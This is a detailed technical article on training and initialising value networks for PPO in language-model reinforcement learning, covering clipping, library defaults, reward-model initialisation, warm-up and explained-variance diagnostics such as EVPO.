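The raw loss is a poor measure of how good the network is because it includes the noise in the returns. For a reward of 0 or 1 with success probability $p$, this noise adds $p(1-p)$ to the expected loss. If $p=0.5$ at every prefix, a perfect network has a loss of 0.25, and a network that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere has a loss of 0.26. If the policy's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the loss of a perfect network rises from 0.09 to 0.25. Rewards of −1 and 1 quadruple all of these losses, and many programs halve the squared error before logging it.

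The noise also determines how much data the regression needs. At $p=0.5$, the average of 100 outcomes has a standard error of 0.05, so correcting an error of that size takes on the order of 100 completions with similar prefixes.

### A transformer with a scalar head

The value network is usually a transformer like the policy, but with a scalar head in place of the layer that scores the vocabulary. This head is a linear map from each token's hidden state to one number. With a hidden size of 4,096, it has 4,097 parameters, so nearly all of the network's parameters are in the transformer body. The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so one pass over the prompt and completion gives a prediction for every prefix.

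The prediction $V_\phi(h_t)$ comes from the position of $y_{t-1}$, the last token of the prefix, and the first prediction comes from the last token of the prompt. If a program reads the output one position later, the baseline depends on the token just drawn, which biases the policy gradient.

The value network can share the policy's body or use a separate copy. Sharing saves the memory a second model would need, but the value loss then changes the weights that generate text. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, trained more than 250,000 agents on simulated robots and found that separate networks did better in four of five environments. They also found no downside to making the value network wider. Their networks were small and trained from scratch, with no pretrained knowledge to share, so these results transfer only loosely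 to language models. In the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues, which used language models to write summaries, separate networks also did better.

Current libraries also mostly use a separate value network. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* describes one with the same architecture and tokenizer as the policy. The two models and the text generator take turns on the same GPUs, and the program moves whichever is idle to CPU memory. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documents the TRL training library, which takes a separate value model as an argument but also offers a class that adds a value head to the policy.

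### One update in pseudocode

The following loop covers the whole regression for one batch of completions.

```
# before any update to either network
V_old  = value_net(prompt + completion)     # no gradient
target = make_targets(rewards, V_old)       # no gradient
mask   = 1 where the policy sampled the token, else 0

repeat n_passes times:
    for minibatch in shuffled(batch):
        V   = value_net(minibatch)
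        err = (V - target)^2
        if clip_range is set:
            V_clip = clamp(V, V_old - clip_range, V_old + clip_range)
            err    = max(err, (V_clip - target)^2)
        loss = coefficient * 0.5 * sum(mask * err) / sum(mask)
        backpropagate, limit the gradient norm, take an optimiser step
```

Most programs also standardise the advantages to mean 0 and variance 1 before the policy update. A program that computes the targets by adding the old predictions to the advantages has to do the addition before standardising, or the targets will be on the wrong scale. ByteDance's open-source training library, verl, follows this order.

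The mask excludes every position where the policy did not choose a token. Without it, long prompts could dominate the average. For example, the program in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* pads prompts to 512 tokens and samples at most 53 more, so about 90% of positions belong to the prompt.

Masking the loss is not enough for tool output, because the output sits in the middle of the completion, between tokens the policy wrote. Setting the backward running sum to zero at masked positions works for padding at the end, but here it would cut off every earlier token from the final reward. Instead, verl and NVIDIA carry the running values across the output unchanged, so the calculation treats the last token of the command and the first token the policy writes after reading the output as adjacent. If the network predicts 0.4 before that last command token and 0.7 once the output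 has appeared, the one-step surprise is +0.3, and the policy gets credit for running the command. Because the skipped tokens don't count as steps, a long output does not weaken the signal when λ is below 1.

#### Averaging over tokens or completions

The pseudocode divides the summed error by the number of unmasked tokens, so every token has equal weight. An alternative is to average the error within each completion and then across completions, which can change what the network learns. verl supports both.

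Suppose that from some prefix the policy is equally likely to produce a correct completion of 1,000 tokens or a wrong one of 10,000. Averaging the loss within each completion gives each token of the short completion ten times the weight of a token in the long one. The prediction that minimises the weighted loss is then 10/11 ≈ 0.91, although the value is 0.5. The conditional-mean proof requires the weight of an error to be independent of how the completion turns out, which includes its length. Weighting every token equally avoids the problem, apart from a small bias when a minibatch holds so few completions that one of them noticeably changes the token count.

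According to verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a guide to the library's settings last updated in July 2026, the value network inherits its averaging rule from the policy by default. Switching the policy to per-completion averages therefore also switches the value network, unless the developer overrides the setting.

#### Passes and the loss coefficient

Training on a batch several times gets more use out of completions that take a lot of compute to generate, but it also makes it easier for a large network to memorise them. A completion's tokens share one outcome, so the network can match their targets by identifying the completion, without learning anything that applies to the next batch. The clipped objective limits how far repeated passes change the policy, but the value regression has no such limit unless the developer adds one.

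The loss coefficient multiplies the value loss before the program adds it to the policy loss. It matters a great deal when the policy and value networks share a body, because both losses update the same weights. With separate networks, it has almost no effect under Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying the loss by 0.1 shrinks both the gradient and the estimate and leaves the step unchanged. The coefficient can still matter if the gradient norm is capped, because a smaller loss triggers the cap less often, or if gradients are tiny, because Adam adds a small constant to the denominator. Changing the learning rate is a better way to speed up or slow down the training of a separate value network.

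### Value clipping

The 2017 PPO paper fits the value network by plain regression. As Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, pointed out, OpenAI's standard code used a different loss, modelled on the clipped policy objective:

$$L^V=\max\Big[\big(V_\phi-\hat V\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\phi,\,V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\,V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v)-\hat V\big)^2\Big].$$

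Here $\hat V$ is the target and $\varepsilon_v$ is the clip range. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code used the same loss (Huang, Liu and von Werra, 2023, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*), and later libraries copied it.

Suppose the old prediction was 0.50, earlier gradient steps on the batch have raised it to 0.75, and the clip range is 0.2. The clipped prediction is then 0.70.

| Target | Unclipped loss | Clipped loss | Loss in use | Effect on the prediction |
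|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | Clipped | None, since 0.70 is a constant |
| 0 | 0.5625 | 0.49 | Unclipped | Lowers it |

The gradient is zero if the target is 1, because the prediction has already moved more than 0.2 towards it. If the target is 0, the prediction has moved away from it, and the full gradient moves the prediction back down.

This asymmetry matters when the targets are noisy. If the true success rate is 0.9, nine in ten targets are 1 and the rest are 0. Once the prediction passes 0.7, the targets of 1 stop raising it but the targets of 0 still lower it, so it settles near 0.7 for the rest of the batch. The next batch starts from an old prediction of 0.7 and can reach 0.9, so clipping delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

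The clip does nothing on the first gradient step, because the new and old predictions are identical, so a program that takes one step per batch could delete it. It also does not strictly limit how much a prediction changes, since updates for other tokens alter the same weights and can push a prediction outside the range. Hugging Face and verl both report the fraction of value errors that are clipped, so a developer can see whether the clip is active.

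#### The range depends on the reward scale

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the value clip limits a change in predicted value, which is in units of reward, while the policy clip limits a unitless ratio of probabilities. The effect of a given value clip range therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. A range of 0.2 is a fifth of the scale for rewards between 0 and 1, but a tenth for rewards between −1 and 1.

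The value clip may be far smaller than the range of a reward model's scores. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model's scores ran from about −3 to 12 on the validation data, and the value clip was 0.2. At 0.2 per batch, a prediction 4 points too low would need about 20 batches to catch up. The documentation for RLlib, Ray's reinforcement-learning library, tells users to increase the clip range if they expect large values.

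#### What tests found

Most direct tests of value clipping date from 2020 and come from games and simulated robots. Engstrom and colleagues trained two kinds of simulated walker with every combination of four coding tricks. They list reward scaling, network initialisation and a decaying learning rate as having significant effects, but not value clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping reduced performance at every threshold they tried. By contrast, *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (2020) reports gains on some maps when policy clipping was also on, and suggests that value clipping may help only where the value estimates have high variance.

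There is less evidence from language models. An appendix to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes two combinations that converged: scaled rewards with value clipping, and normalised and clipped rewards and advantages without value clipping. It recommends against mixing them, which is consistent with the dependence on reward scale. In *Back to Basics* (2024), switching off policy and value clipping together made no meaningful difference to learning. When clipping was on, it was active less than 5% of the time on average, because the policy changed slowly between batches.

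None of these experiments tests value clipping on its own in a language model, and none involves the long reasoning traces of current training. The older results give no reason to expect clipping to help much. A sensible starting point is to leave it off, or to set the range wide enough that it affects only sudden jumps in the value predictions.

### Defaults in three current libraries

Developers who don't choose these settings get whatever their library provides. The table compares the defaults of verl and TRL with the reference recipe for NeMo RL.

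| Setting | verl | NeMo RL (NVIDIA) | TRL (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the value network | 0.00001 | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Value clip range | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Loss coefficient | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| λ in the targets | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Maximum completion length, in tokens | 512 | 14,336 | 53 |

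NeMo RL's defaults leave clipping off and the coefficient at 1, but the recipe overrides both. The TRL column closely follows the 2024 replication of OpenAI's summarisation work, including the 53-token limit. Hugging Face now keeps TRL's PPO code in the library's experimental part.

All three programs take four gradient steps per batch. verl splits 1,024 completions into four minibatches and uses each once, while the other two go through the full batch four times, so verl's value network has less opportunity to memorise. With rewards between 0 and 1, verl's clip range of 0.5 rarely matters, because a prediction would have to move by half the reward range within one batch to reach it.

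The last two rows matter most. A λ of 0.95 does limited damage at 53 tokens, but at 14,336 tokens it leaves the final reward almost no weight in the early targets. NeMo RL has a separate λ for the value targets, which should be set to 1 for long completions.

The libraries also differ in the value network's learning rate relative to the policy's. verl sets it to ten times the policy's rate, and TRL uses the same rate for both. NVIDIA comments in its configuration that the value network's rate is typically higher.

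### The T1 recipe

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) at Tencent give one of the most detailed recent accounts of these choices at large scale in *T1*. They trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, with more than 300 tool calls in the longest attempts. They sampled one attempt per task in each batch, so there was no group of completions to average and the value network was the only baseline.

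The value network is a full-size copy of the policy's architecture with a scalar head. The two networks share the same GPUs, and the program swaps them in and out. The reward arrives at the last token, with λ = 1 and no discounting, so the network has to predict the final score from each prefix. The loss is the clipped squared error with a range of 0.2, and it excludes tool output. There is no KL penalty. The optimiser is Adam with a constant learning rate, and each batch contains 512 attempts.

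The score is the number of automated tests the attempt passes, divided by 20. Yang and colleagues kept the divisor fixed because dividing by the best result in each batch would have changed the meaning of the targets from step to step. On this scale, the clip range of 0.2 corresponds to four passed tests. The median task has only four tests, so for half of the tasks the range covers every score the model could get.

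#### Value network first, then policy

At each step the program trains the value network before the policy. NeMo RL uses the same order, following verl. With separate networks, the order does not affect the result, because the advantages and targets are already fixed and neither update uses anything the other produces. The order is mainly a convenience for programs that swap two large networks through the same GPUs.

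#### A faster learning rate for the value network

The value network's learning rate was 0.000015 and the policy's was 0.000001, a ratio of 15, although the paper's introduction gives the ratio as 30. The team reasons that the value network can tolerate larger steps because it is trained by supervised regression, whereas updates to the policy change its behaviour. A large policy step also changes the data in the next batch, while an error in the value network affects the data only through later policy updates.

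The evidence for a high ratio comes from exploratory runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. Raising the ratio from 10 to 20 increased explained variance from −39 to +0.11, and a ratio of 30 shortened the value network's initial training further. The reward was about the same across these settings.

At an explained variance of −39, the errors have 40 times the variance of the returns, so using the predictions as a baseline makes the advantages far noisier than a constant would. At +0.11, the network removes 11% of the variance, which is barely better than a constant. The network went from very harmful to nearly useless, so the flat reward is less surprising than the jump in explained variance suggests. The team concluded that the training data was holding the policy back and worked on the data next. The result shows that a ratio of 10, verl's default, can be too low for a large model on long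 tasks. It does not show that 20 or 15 is best, or that a value network that learns faster improves the policy.

#### Initial training and the final run

For the main run, the team first trained a value network for one pass over a separate set of about 15,000 terminal tasks. They carried over its weights but not the optimiser's state, and needed only two batches of recalibration on the new tasks. Explained variance never went negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this pretraining, explained variance started at −33.6 and was below zero for 30 of the 58 logged steps.

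That comparison overstates what the preparation achieved, because the earlier run also used different tasks and a reward of 0 or 1. The test-count reward is probably easier to predict. An attempt at a task with four tests can earn at most 0.2, while an attempt at one with twenty can earn 1, so a network that only estimates the number of tests from the prompt would explain some of the variance between attempts. A high explained variance on this reward therefore does not necessarily mean the network can tell a promising attempt from a failing one at the same task.

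The full recipe raised the share of solved tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. The team also changed the reward, the task selection and the handling of tokens between the sampling and training software, so the gain can't be credited to the value network. The run does show that a full-size value network with Monte Carlo targets and a much higher learning rate than the policy's can work at this scale.

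## Initialising the value network before the policy moves

The first policy update uses predictions that the value network made before it was fitted to any returns. Poor initial weights slow training, as in any regression, but here they also affect the policy, which generates all the later data. Developers therefore have to choose which weights to start the value network from and how long to train it before updating the policy.

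### Where the starting weights come from

The oldest choice for initialising the value network is a copy of the reward model. It already outputs one number per token position, it has learned to tell good answers from bad ones, and in RLHF its scores are on the same scale as the returns. The case for it is weaker when an automatic checker provides the reward, because there may be no reward model to copy, and a borrowed one may give scores from −3 to 12 where the checker gives 0 or 1.

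The value network can also start as a copy of the policy with a new scalar head. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts both networks from the same fine-tuned model. This needs no extra model, and the value network begins with the policy's representation of the text it assesses. But the head is initialised randomly, so the first predictions contain no information about success.

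A developer can also continue from a value network trained in an earlier run, as the T1 team did. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the first run builds the value network by copying the policy and adding a new head, trains it alone for 30 steps, and then trains both networks together. The next stage takes its policy from step 700 and its value network from step 800, so the value network has already fitted 100 further steps of an improving policy. This option gives the best first predictions if the reward and the length limit stay the same, because changing either changes the correct values.

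### Why early RLHF copied the reward model

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* follows OpenAI's summarisation work in initialising the value network as a copy of the reward model, on the grounds that a warm start improves the first gradients the policy receives and reduces its drift from the starting model. It also prints the reward model's output at each token of one summary, which shows what the copied network predicts at the start of training. Over the opening words, "Been with GF for 15", the outputs lie between −4.47 and −7.04. Over the last five tokens they are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. The reward model was trained to give a score only at the final token, where the output is 0.65.

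The early numbers are badly wrong as value predictions. The final score was 0.65, so a sensible forecast from the opening words would have been near the policy's average score, not −5. The error did limited damage because the summaries were short and the network had time to correct it. Even with the value clip, correcting a prediction by 5 points takes only about 25 of the run's roughly 1,950 batches.

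### How the copy fails on long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues found that plain PPO, with the value network initialised as a copy of the reward model, failed at the start of training on competition mathematics. Completions became much shorter, and accuracy fell with them. The checker scored only the final answer and there was no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward favoured short completions, which made the advantages the likely cause.

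The problem comes from the reward model's outputs before the last token, which its training never fitted. These outputs tend to be low and to rise as the completion nears its end. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low values to the text being incomplete. In GAE, a rise in the predictions increases the advantage estimates of the tokens before it.

Suppose a five-token completion has no KL penalty, the reward is 1 or −1, and the copied network's predictions rise from −1 to 1 regardless of the reward. With λ = 0.95, the advantages are as follows.

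| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage if the answer is right | Advantage if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.43 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.98 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

If the policy always solves this problem, the true value is 1 at every prefix and every true advantage is 0. The copied network instead gives the first token an advantage of 1.85, and a positive one even in a failed completion. In a completion of several thousand tokens, the outcome has almost no weight in the early advantages, so the network's rising predictions make those advantages positive whether the answer is right or wrong.

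The general rule follows from the GAE formula. Write $e_t=V_\phi(h_t)-V^\pi(h_t)$ for the prediction error at token $t$. The advantage is then off by

$$-e_t+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e_{t+l},$$

which is roughly the average error over the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens minus the error now. A constant error cancels, except near the end of the completion. A rising one does not. With λ = 0.95 only the rise over the next 20 tokens or so counts: a steady climb from −1 to 1 over 5,000 tokens would add just 0.008 to each advantage. Yuan and colleagues found the largest advantages on the earliest tokens, so the predictions probably climbed most steeply there.

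They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote less. That step needs more explanation, because a bonus shared by every possible next token acts as a baseline and averages out, leaving only the differences between tokens to change the policy. Suppose the copied network predicts −0.5 partway through a solution. A phrase that announces the answer makes the text look nearly finished and raises the prediction to 0.3, while a phrase that begins a check leaves it at −0.5. The first phrase produces a surprise of 0.8 and the second produces none, so the policy learns to finish early even if checking would have made a correct answer more likely. The paper does not test this explanation, but the explanation fits the plain PPO run in *VAPO*, where the model ended up answering questions without reasoning and scored 5 on the 2024 AIME.

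A new head with very small weights avoids this failure. It predicts about 0 everywhere, so its predictions have no slope to mislead the policy. With λ = 0.95, the early tokens then get almost no advantage, which wastes samples but doesn't train the policy to stop early.

### Training the value network against a frozen policy

VC-PPO delays the policy updates until the value network has been trained. It freezes the policy, samples completions from it, and regresses the value network on Monte Carlo returns until the loss levels off. It then saves the network and loads it at the start of every later experiment with the same policy. Because the policy is frozen, the true values don't change, so this stage is ordinary supervised learning. After this stage, Yuan and colleagues no longer saw the completions collapse in length.

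With a context of 8,000 tokens, pretraining the value network and using the separate λ together raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's single-attempt AIME score from 5.6 with plain PPO to 41.9. To find the best length of pretraining, the team saved the value network at three points and compared the resulting policies after 100 steps of training. Stopping at 100 steps probably explains why these policies score below 41.9.

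| Test | 50 pretraining steps | 100 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 20.6 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| AIME, 32 attempts | 56.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| GPQA | 43.9 | 48.5 | 48.4 |
| Codeforces | 7.7 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

Going from 50 to 100 steps improved every measure. Going from 100 to 150 lowered the single-attempt AIME score and left the other scores about the same. Yuan and colleagues suggest overfitting, but the drop could also be noise, because there is only one score per setting. The table is much stronger evidence that 50 steps were too few than that 150 were too many.

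The loss fell quickly at first, then slowly. The team interprets the fast phase as the predictions moving into the range of the returns, and the slow phase as the network learning which tokens make success more likely. Moving a reward model's outputs from their own scale to the range from −1 to 1 requires little more than changing the head. If training stops at the end of the fast phase, the network predicts the right average return but has learned little about which tokens make success more likely. The gain between 50 and 100 steps suggests that the slow phase matters, although the paper does not say at which step it began.

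The published table doesn't show how much of the rise from 5.6 to 41.9 came from pretraining, because it has no run with the separate λ and without pretraining. *VAPO* reports a run of this kind. Its full method starts the value network as a copy of a reward model and trains it for 50 steps before the policy moves. Without those 50 steps, and with everything else in place, the 2024 AIME score fell from 60 to 11, and training collapsed in the same way as plain PPO. Each of the other six removals lowered the score less. This is the best evidence that a copied reward model needs pretraining before long-reasoning runs. It doesn't show whether training would also have collapsed with a copy of the policy and a small new head.

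### Where the starting point mattered less

Researchers had already tested pretraining in 2023 while tuning PPO for 7-billion-parameter chat models. They compared a value network copied from the reward model, one copied from the fine-tuned policy with a random head, and one trained before the policy moved. The first two converged to similar results and differed only in early stability. The pretrained network made training steadier, and the researchers recommended pretraining as a general replacement for slowly raising the learning rate. Pretraining was a small improvement for short chat answers but necessary for long reasoning.

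Two reports from 2024 support initialising the value network from a reward model. In the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, a value network copied from the reward model had a higher loss at first than one copied from the fine-tuned policy, but a lower loss after about 20 iterations. The report suggests that the reward model was better at assessing answers. Its developers also trained the value network for 50 iterations with the policy frozen. *Tulu 3* tested both starting points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with an automatic checker supplying the reward and completions of at most 1,024 tokens. Starting from a general reward model gave the highest test score and also higher averages on other tasks.

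These results are compatible with the collapse. A reward model's weights contain useful knowledge about answers, but its raw outputs at early positions are misleading. On short completions, a value network initialised from a reward model can unlearn these outputs while the policy trains. On long completions, the policy may lose its habit of reasoning before the network has unlearned them, so the network has to do so before policy training starts. VAPO's own final run initialised the value network from a reward model and worked.

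Pretraining the value network most clearly failed to help in a test by Qi and colleagues on 1,460 problems that the policy could already solve. They updated both networks from the first iteration. Several features of the test made it easier to do without pretraining. The value network saw each problem about a thousand times over the whole run, and its learning rate was ten times the policy's. The basic recipe also used λ = 1, so the network served only as a baseline. In their experiments on larger problem sets, Qi and colleagues still began every method that had a value network with 15 iterations of value training alone.

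### Which completions to pretrain on

VC-PPO samples only from the starting policy, so the values it gives are correct only for that policy. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 5.0% of completions longer than 24,000 tokens from its 35-billion-parameter starting model were correct, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps of training. A value network pretrained on the starting model's completions learns that very long completions nearly always fail. This becomes badly wrong as the policy improves, and until the network adjusts, it undervalues tokens that extend a promising solution.

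They therefore pretrained a second network on 327,680 completions from policies of different strengths, collected during earlier experiments. Its predictions were more accurate early in the policy's training, and the policy learned faster. The advantage shrank as the first network adapted, and after 1,600 steps the two policies averaged 80.8 and 79.9 across seven benchmarks. The comparison is heavily confounded because the mixed data contained almost ten times as many tokens as the 65,536 completions from the starting policy, so either the variety or the amount of data could explain the 0.9-point difference.

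The mixed data give targets that are biased in principle, because they estimate the value of a prefix under an average of several policies, most of them stronger than the one about to train. The bias is tolerable because the policy should soon become more like the stronger ones, and because later regression on fresh completions removes it. But the developer must already have a stronger policy, so the method suits a laboratory repeating a training run better than one doing its first. Hou and colleagues also call a larger pretraining corpus essential, but they don't publish a comparison that isolates its effect.

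### Starting a new head

A randomly initialised head needs a suitable scale. For head weights $w$, hidden state $h$, return $G$ and error $e=w^\top h-G$, the gradient of $\tfrac12e^2$ is $eh$ with respect to the head weights and $ew$ with respect to the hidden state. At the start $w$ is small, so the head receives a large gradient and the transformer body receives a tiny one. In the 35-billion-parameter network of Shen and colleagues, the head's 2,048 weights accounted for more than 99% of the squared gradient norm over the first ten updates.

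The team drew the head's initial weights with a standard deviation of $1/(H+1)$, where $H$ is the hidden size. For $H$ = 2,048 this is about 0.0005. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, the first predictions scatter around zero by about 0.02, compared with 0.45 for a standard deviation of 0.01. Over the first 20 updates, the average loss was 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 0.45 with the smaller one. Rewards were 1 or −1 and the loss was half the squared error, so always predicting zero would have given a loss of 0.5, and the head with larger initial weights was at first worse than having no network. After 342 updates most of the difference had gone, with losses of 0.24 and 0.21.

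They also raised the cap on the total gradient norm from 1 to 10, reasoning that when the head's gradient triggers the cap, the body's gradient shrinks too. The share of capped updates fell from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the final loss was 0.20 with either cap and with none. This is expected with Adam, which largely cancels a steady rescaling of the gradient. The higher cap made no visible difference to the fit, but the small head is worth copying because it requires nothing extra.

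### When to stop

Published warm-ups range from 15 iterations to 100 steps, but these counts do not transfer between programs because a step can cover a thousand completions in one and eight thousand in another. The training loss is also not enough to decide when to end the warm-up, because it includes the irreducible noise in the returns and keeps falling if the network memorises the training data.

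A better test uses completions of prompts that the developer kept out of the pretraining data, sampled from the same frozen policy. Warm-up is complete when the loss on these completions stops falling after the slow phase, not at the first bend in the curve. Explained variance on the same completions measures how much the network has learned beyond the average return. (VC-PPO's instructions tell the developer to wait for "sufficiently low values" of both metrics, which must be a slip in the case of explained variance, where higher is better.)

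Averaging the prediction error $G_t-V_\phi(h_t)$ by token position checks directly for the fault that causes the collapse. For a fixed policy, the average over all completions that reach a given position should be close to zero. If it is clearly positive at early positions, the network still undervalues unfinished text, and the policy should stay frozen. This check can pass even if the network's predictions don't distinguish between individual completions, so the loss on held-out prompts is still needed.

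The main risk of an overlong warm-up is memorisation. If the prompts repeat, fresh completions give only limited protection, because the network can memorise each prompt's success rate and predict it without using the solution. VC-PPO's training set consisted of past AIME problems and some constructed ones, so memorisation is a plausible reason for the lower AIME score after 150 steps. An overlong warm-up also wastes computation, since every extra step refines the values of a policy that is about to change. A developer who saves the network at several points, as Yuan and colleagues did, can go back to the version with the lowest held-out loss.

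## Checking whether the predictions are accurate

A falling loss shows that the value network is learning something, but most of the fall can come from learning the average return. *Unlocking the Critic* describes a 4-billion-parameter run in which the value loss fell from 19 to about 0.05 over 800 steps. Rewards were 0 or 1, and the network's average prediction started at −5.5. If about half the completions were correct and the program logged half the squared error, predicting 0.5 for every prefix would give a loss of 0.125. Learning the average, which took about 20 steps, would then account for more than 99% of the fall, and learning to tell promising prefixes from poor ones would account for the rest.

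Other checks measure that remainder more directly but require increasing amounts of computation. Explained variance uses numbers the program already has, ranking checks need several completions of the same problem, and comparing the predictions with true success rates requires generating new continuations.

### Explained variance

Explained variance compares the spread of the prediction errors with the spread of the returns:

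$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V_\phi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}.$$

Both variances are computed across the prefixes in a batch. The table shows two networks' predictions for four prefixes, each from a different completion.

| Completion | Return | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The returns have a variance of 0.25. Network A's errors are 0.1, 0.4, −0.5 and −0.2, with a variance of 0.1125, so its explained variance is 1 − 0.1125/0.25 = 0.55. Network B's errors have a variance of 0.5125, so its explained variance is −1.05. A network that predicted the same number for every prefix would score 0.

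Explained variance depends on what the program uses as $G$. Even network B could score almost 1 against bootstrapped targets that consist mostly of its own earlier predictions, a problem that Qi and colleagues ran into. A program that bootstraps should therefore sum the observed rewards separately and compute explained variance against those sums.

Adding a constant to every prediction does not change the explained variance. If 0.3 is added to all of network A's predictions, its explained variance stays at 0.55, although the mean squared error roughly doubles from 0.115 to 0.235. Kazemnejad and colleagues use a version with the squared errors in the numerator, which this shift would lower from 0.54 to 0.06. Logging the average prediction next to the average return also reveals the offset. At λ = 1, an offset does no harm if the program standardises the advantages, because subtracting their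 mean removes it.

The predictions should also be made before the network is updated on the batch being scored. After the update, it may have memorised the outcomes, so a high score on that batch is weak evidence that it will predict the next one accurately.

### What the sign shows

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, worked out when a value network makes the advantages less noisy than a constant baseline would. They write the return as $G=V^\pi+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the luck in the rest of the completion, and the prediction as $V_\phi=V^\pi+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the network's error. Three variances matter:

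- $R$ is the variance of the luck $\varepsilon$.
- $P_A$ is the variance of the network's error $\delta$.
- $P_B$ is the variance of the true values from one prefix to another.

If luck and error are uncorrelated, $\mathrm{Var}(G-V_\phi)=P_A+R$ and $\mathrm{Var}(G)=P_B+R$, so

$$\mathrm{EV}=\frac{P_B-P_A}{P_B+R}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the explained variance depends only on whether $P_B$ exceeds $P_A$. A constant baseline set to the average value differs from each prefix's true value by an amount with variance $P_B$. When λ = 1, the advantages have variance $R+P_A$ with the network and $R+P_B$ with the constant. The network therefore makes the advantages less noisy than the constant would if the explained variance is positive, and noisier if it is negative.

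The formula also shows that even a perfect network has an explained variance below 1 when it is measured against sampled returns. If half the prefixes have a success rate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, then $P_B$ = 0.09 and $R$ = 0.16, so exact predictions give an explained variance of 0.36. A low positive value may therefore reflect an unpredictable task rather than a poor network.

The assumption that luck and error are uncorrelated holds on fresh completions, because luck averages to zero at every prefix whatever the network predicts. It fails if the network has already trained on the completions, or if the "return" contains the network's own predictions. The result also assumes λ = 1, because with a smaller λ the network's errors enter the advantages in other ways.

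When a developer compares a value network with a group-mean method, the constant should be the average return for one prompt, not the whole batch, because that is what the method subtracts. In the example above, suppose that the success rates of 0.2 and 0.8 belong to two prompts and never change within a completion. A network that has learned only these two numbers has an explained variance of 0.36 over the batch but 0 within each prompt, and a group average would supply the same information without a network. The algorithm in *EVPO* makes the per-prompt comparison by computing explained variance separately for each prompt's completions.

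#### Adding noise and taking it away

Pan and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. During PPO training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 steps. During those steps, the policy's gradients were large and its success rate was low and unstable.

That is only a correlation, so they also deliberately made a good value network less accurate. They trained a policy and value network to convergence on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a slippery grid, then added random noise to every value prediction and trained for another 150 steps. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10, while the average value was about 0.5. Success fell steadily as the noise grew, and training collapsed at a standard deviation of 10.

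This shows that noisy predictions harm the policy, but not that the boundary is at an explained variance of zero. PPO solved about 61% of FrozenLake games at its best, so the variance of the returns was about 0.24. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 therefore lowers explained variance by about 0.4, and the next level lowers it by about 4, but the collapse came at an explained variance of roughly −400.

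Two further experiments removed noise at the start of training. In one, the program used the average return as the baseline for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake while the value network trained. In the other, the value network trained alone for 200 steps before policy training began. Both made training faster and steadier. The temporary baseline is more attractive because it needs no extra completions, whereas training the value network alone takes as many steps as the team's entire main run on FrozenLake.

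#### Switching between the two baselines

EVPO automates the choice by computing explained variance for the completions of a prompt at each step. If the result is positive, it subtracts the network's predictions; otherwise it subtracts the prompt's average return. The value network keeps training in either case. Pan and colleagues derive the rule from the Kalman filter, a method for combining two noisy estimates, which would give the average a weight of $P_A/(P_A+P_B)$ and the network the rest. Computing that weight requires the true values, but the sign of explained variance shows whether the weight is above or below one half, so EVPO rounds it to 1 or 0.

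The experiments compared EVPO with four other methods. StarPO-S is a PPO variant that filters out the groups of completions whose rewards vary least, and DAPO is a variant of GRPO. WebShop is a simulated shopping site. The mathematics runs used a 7-billion-parameter model. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
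| No training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

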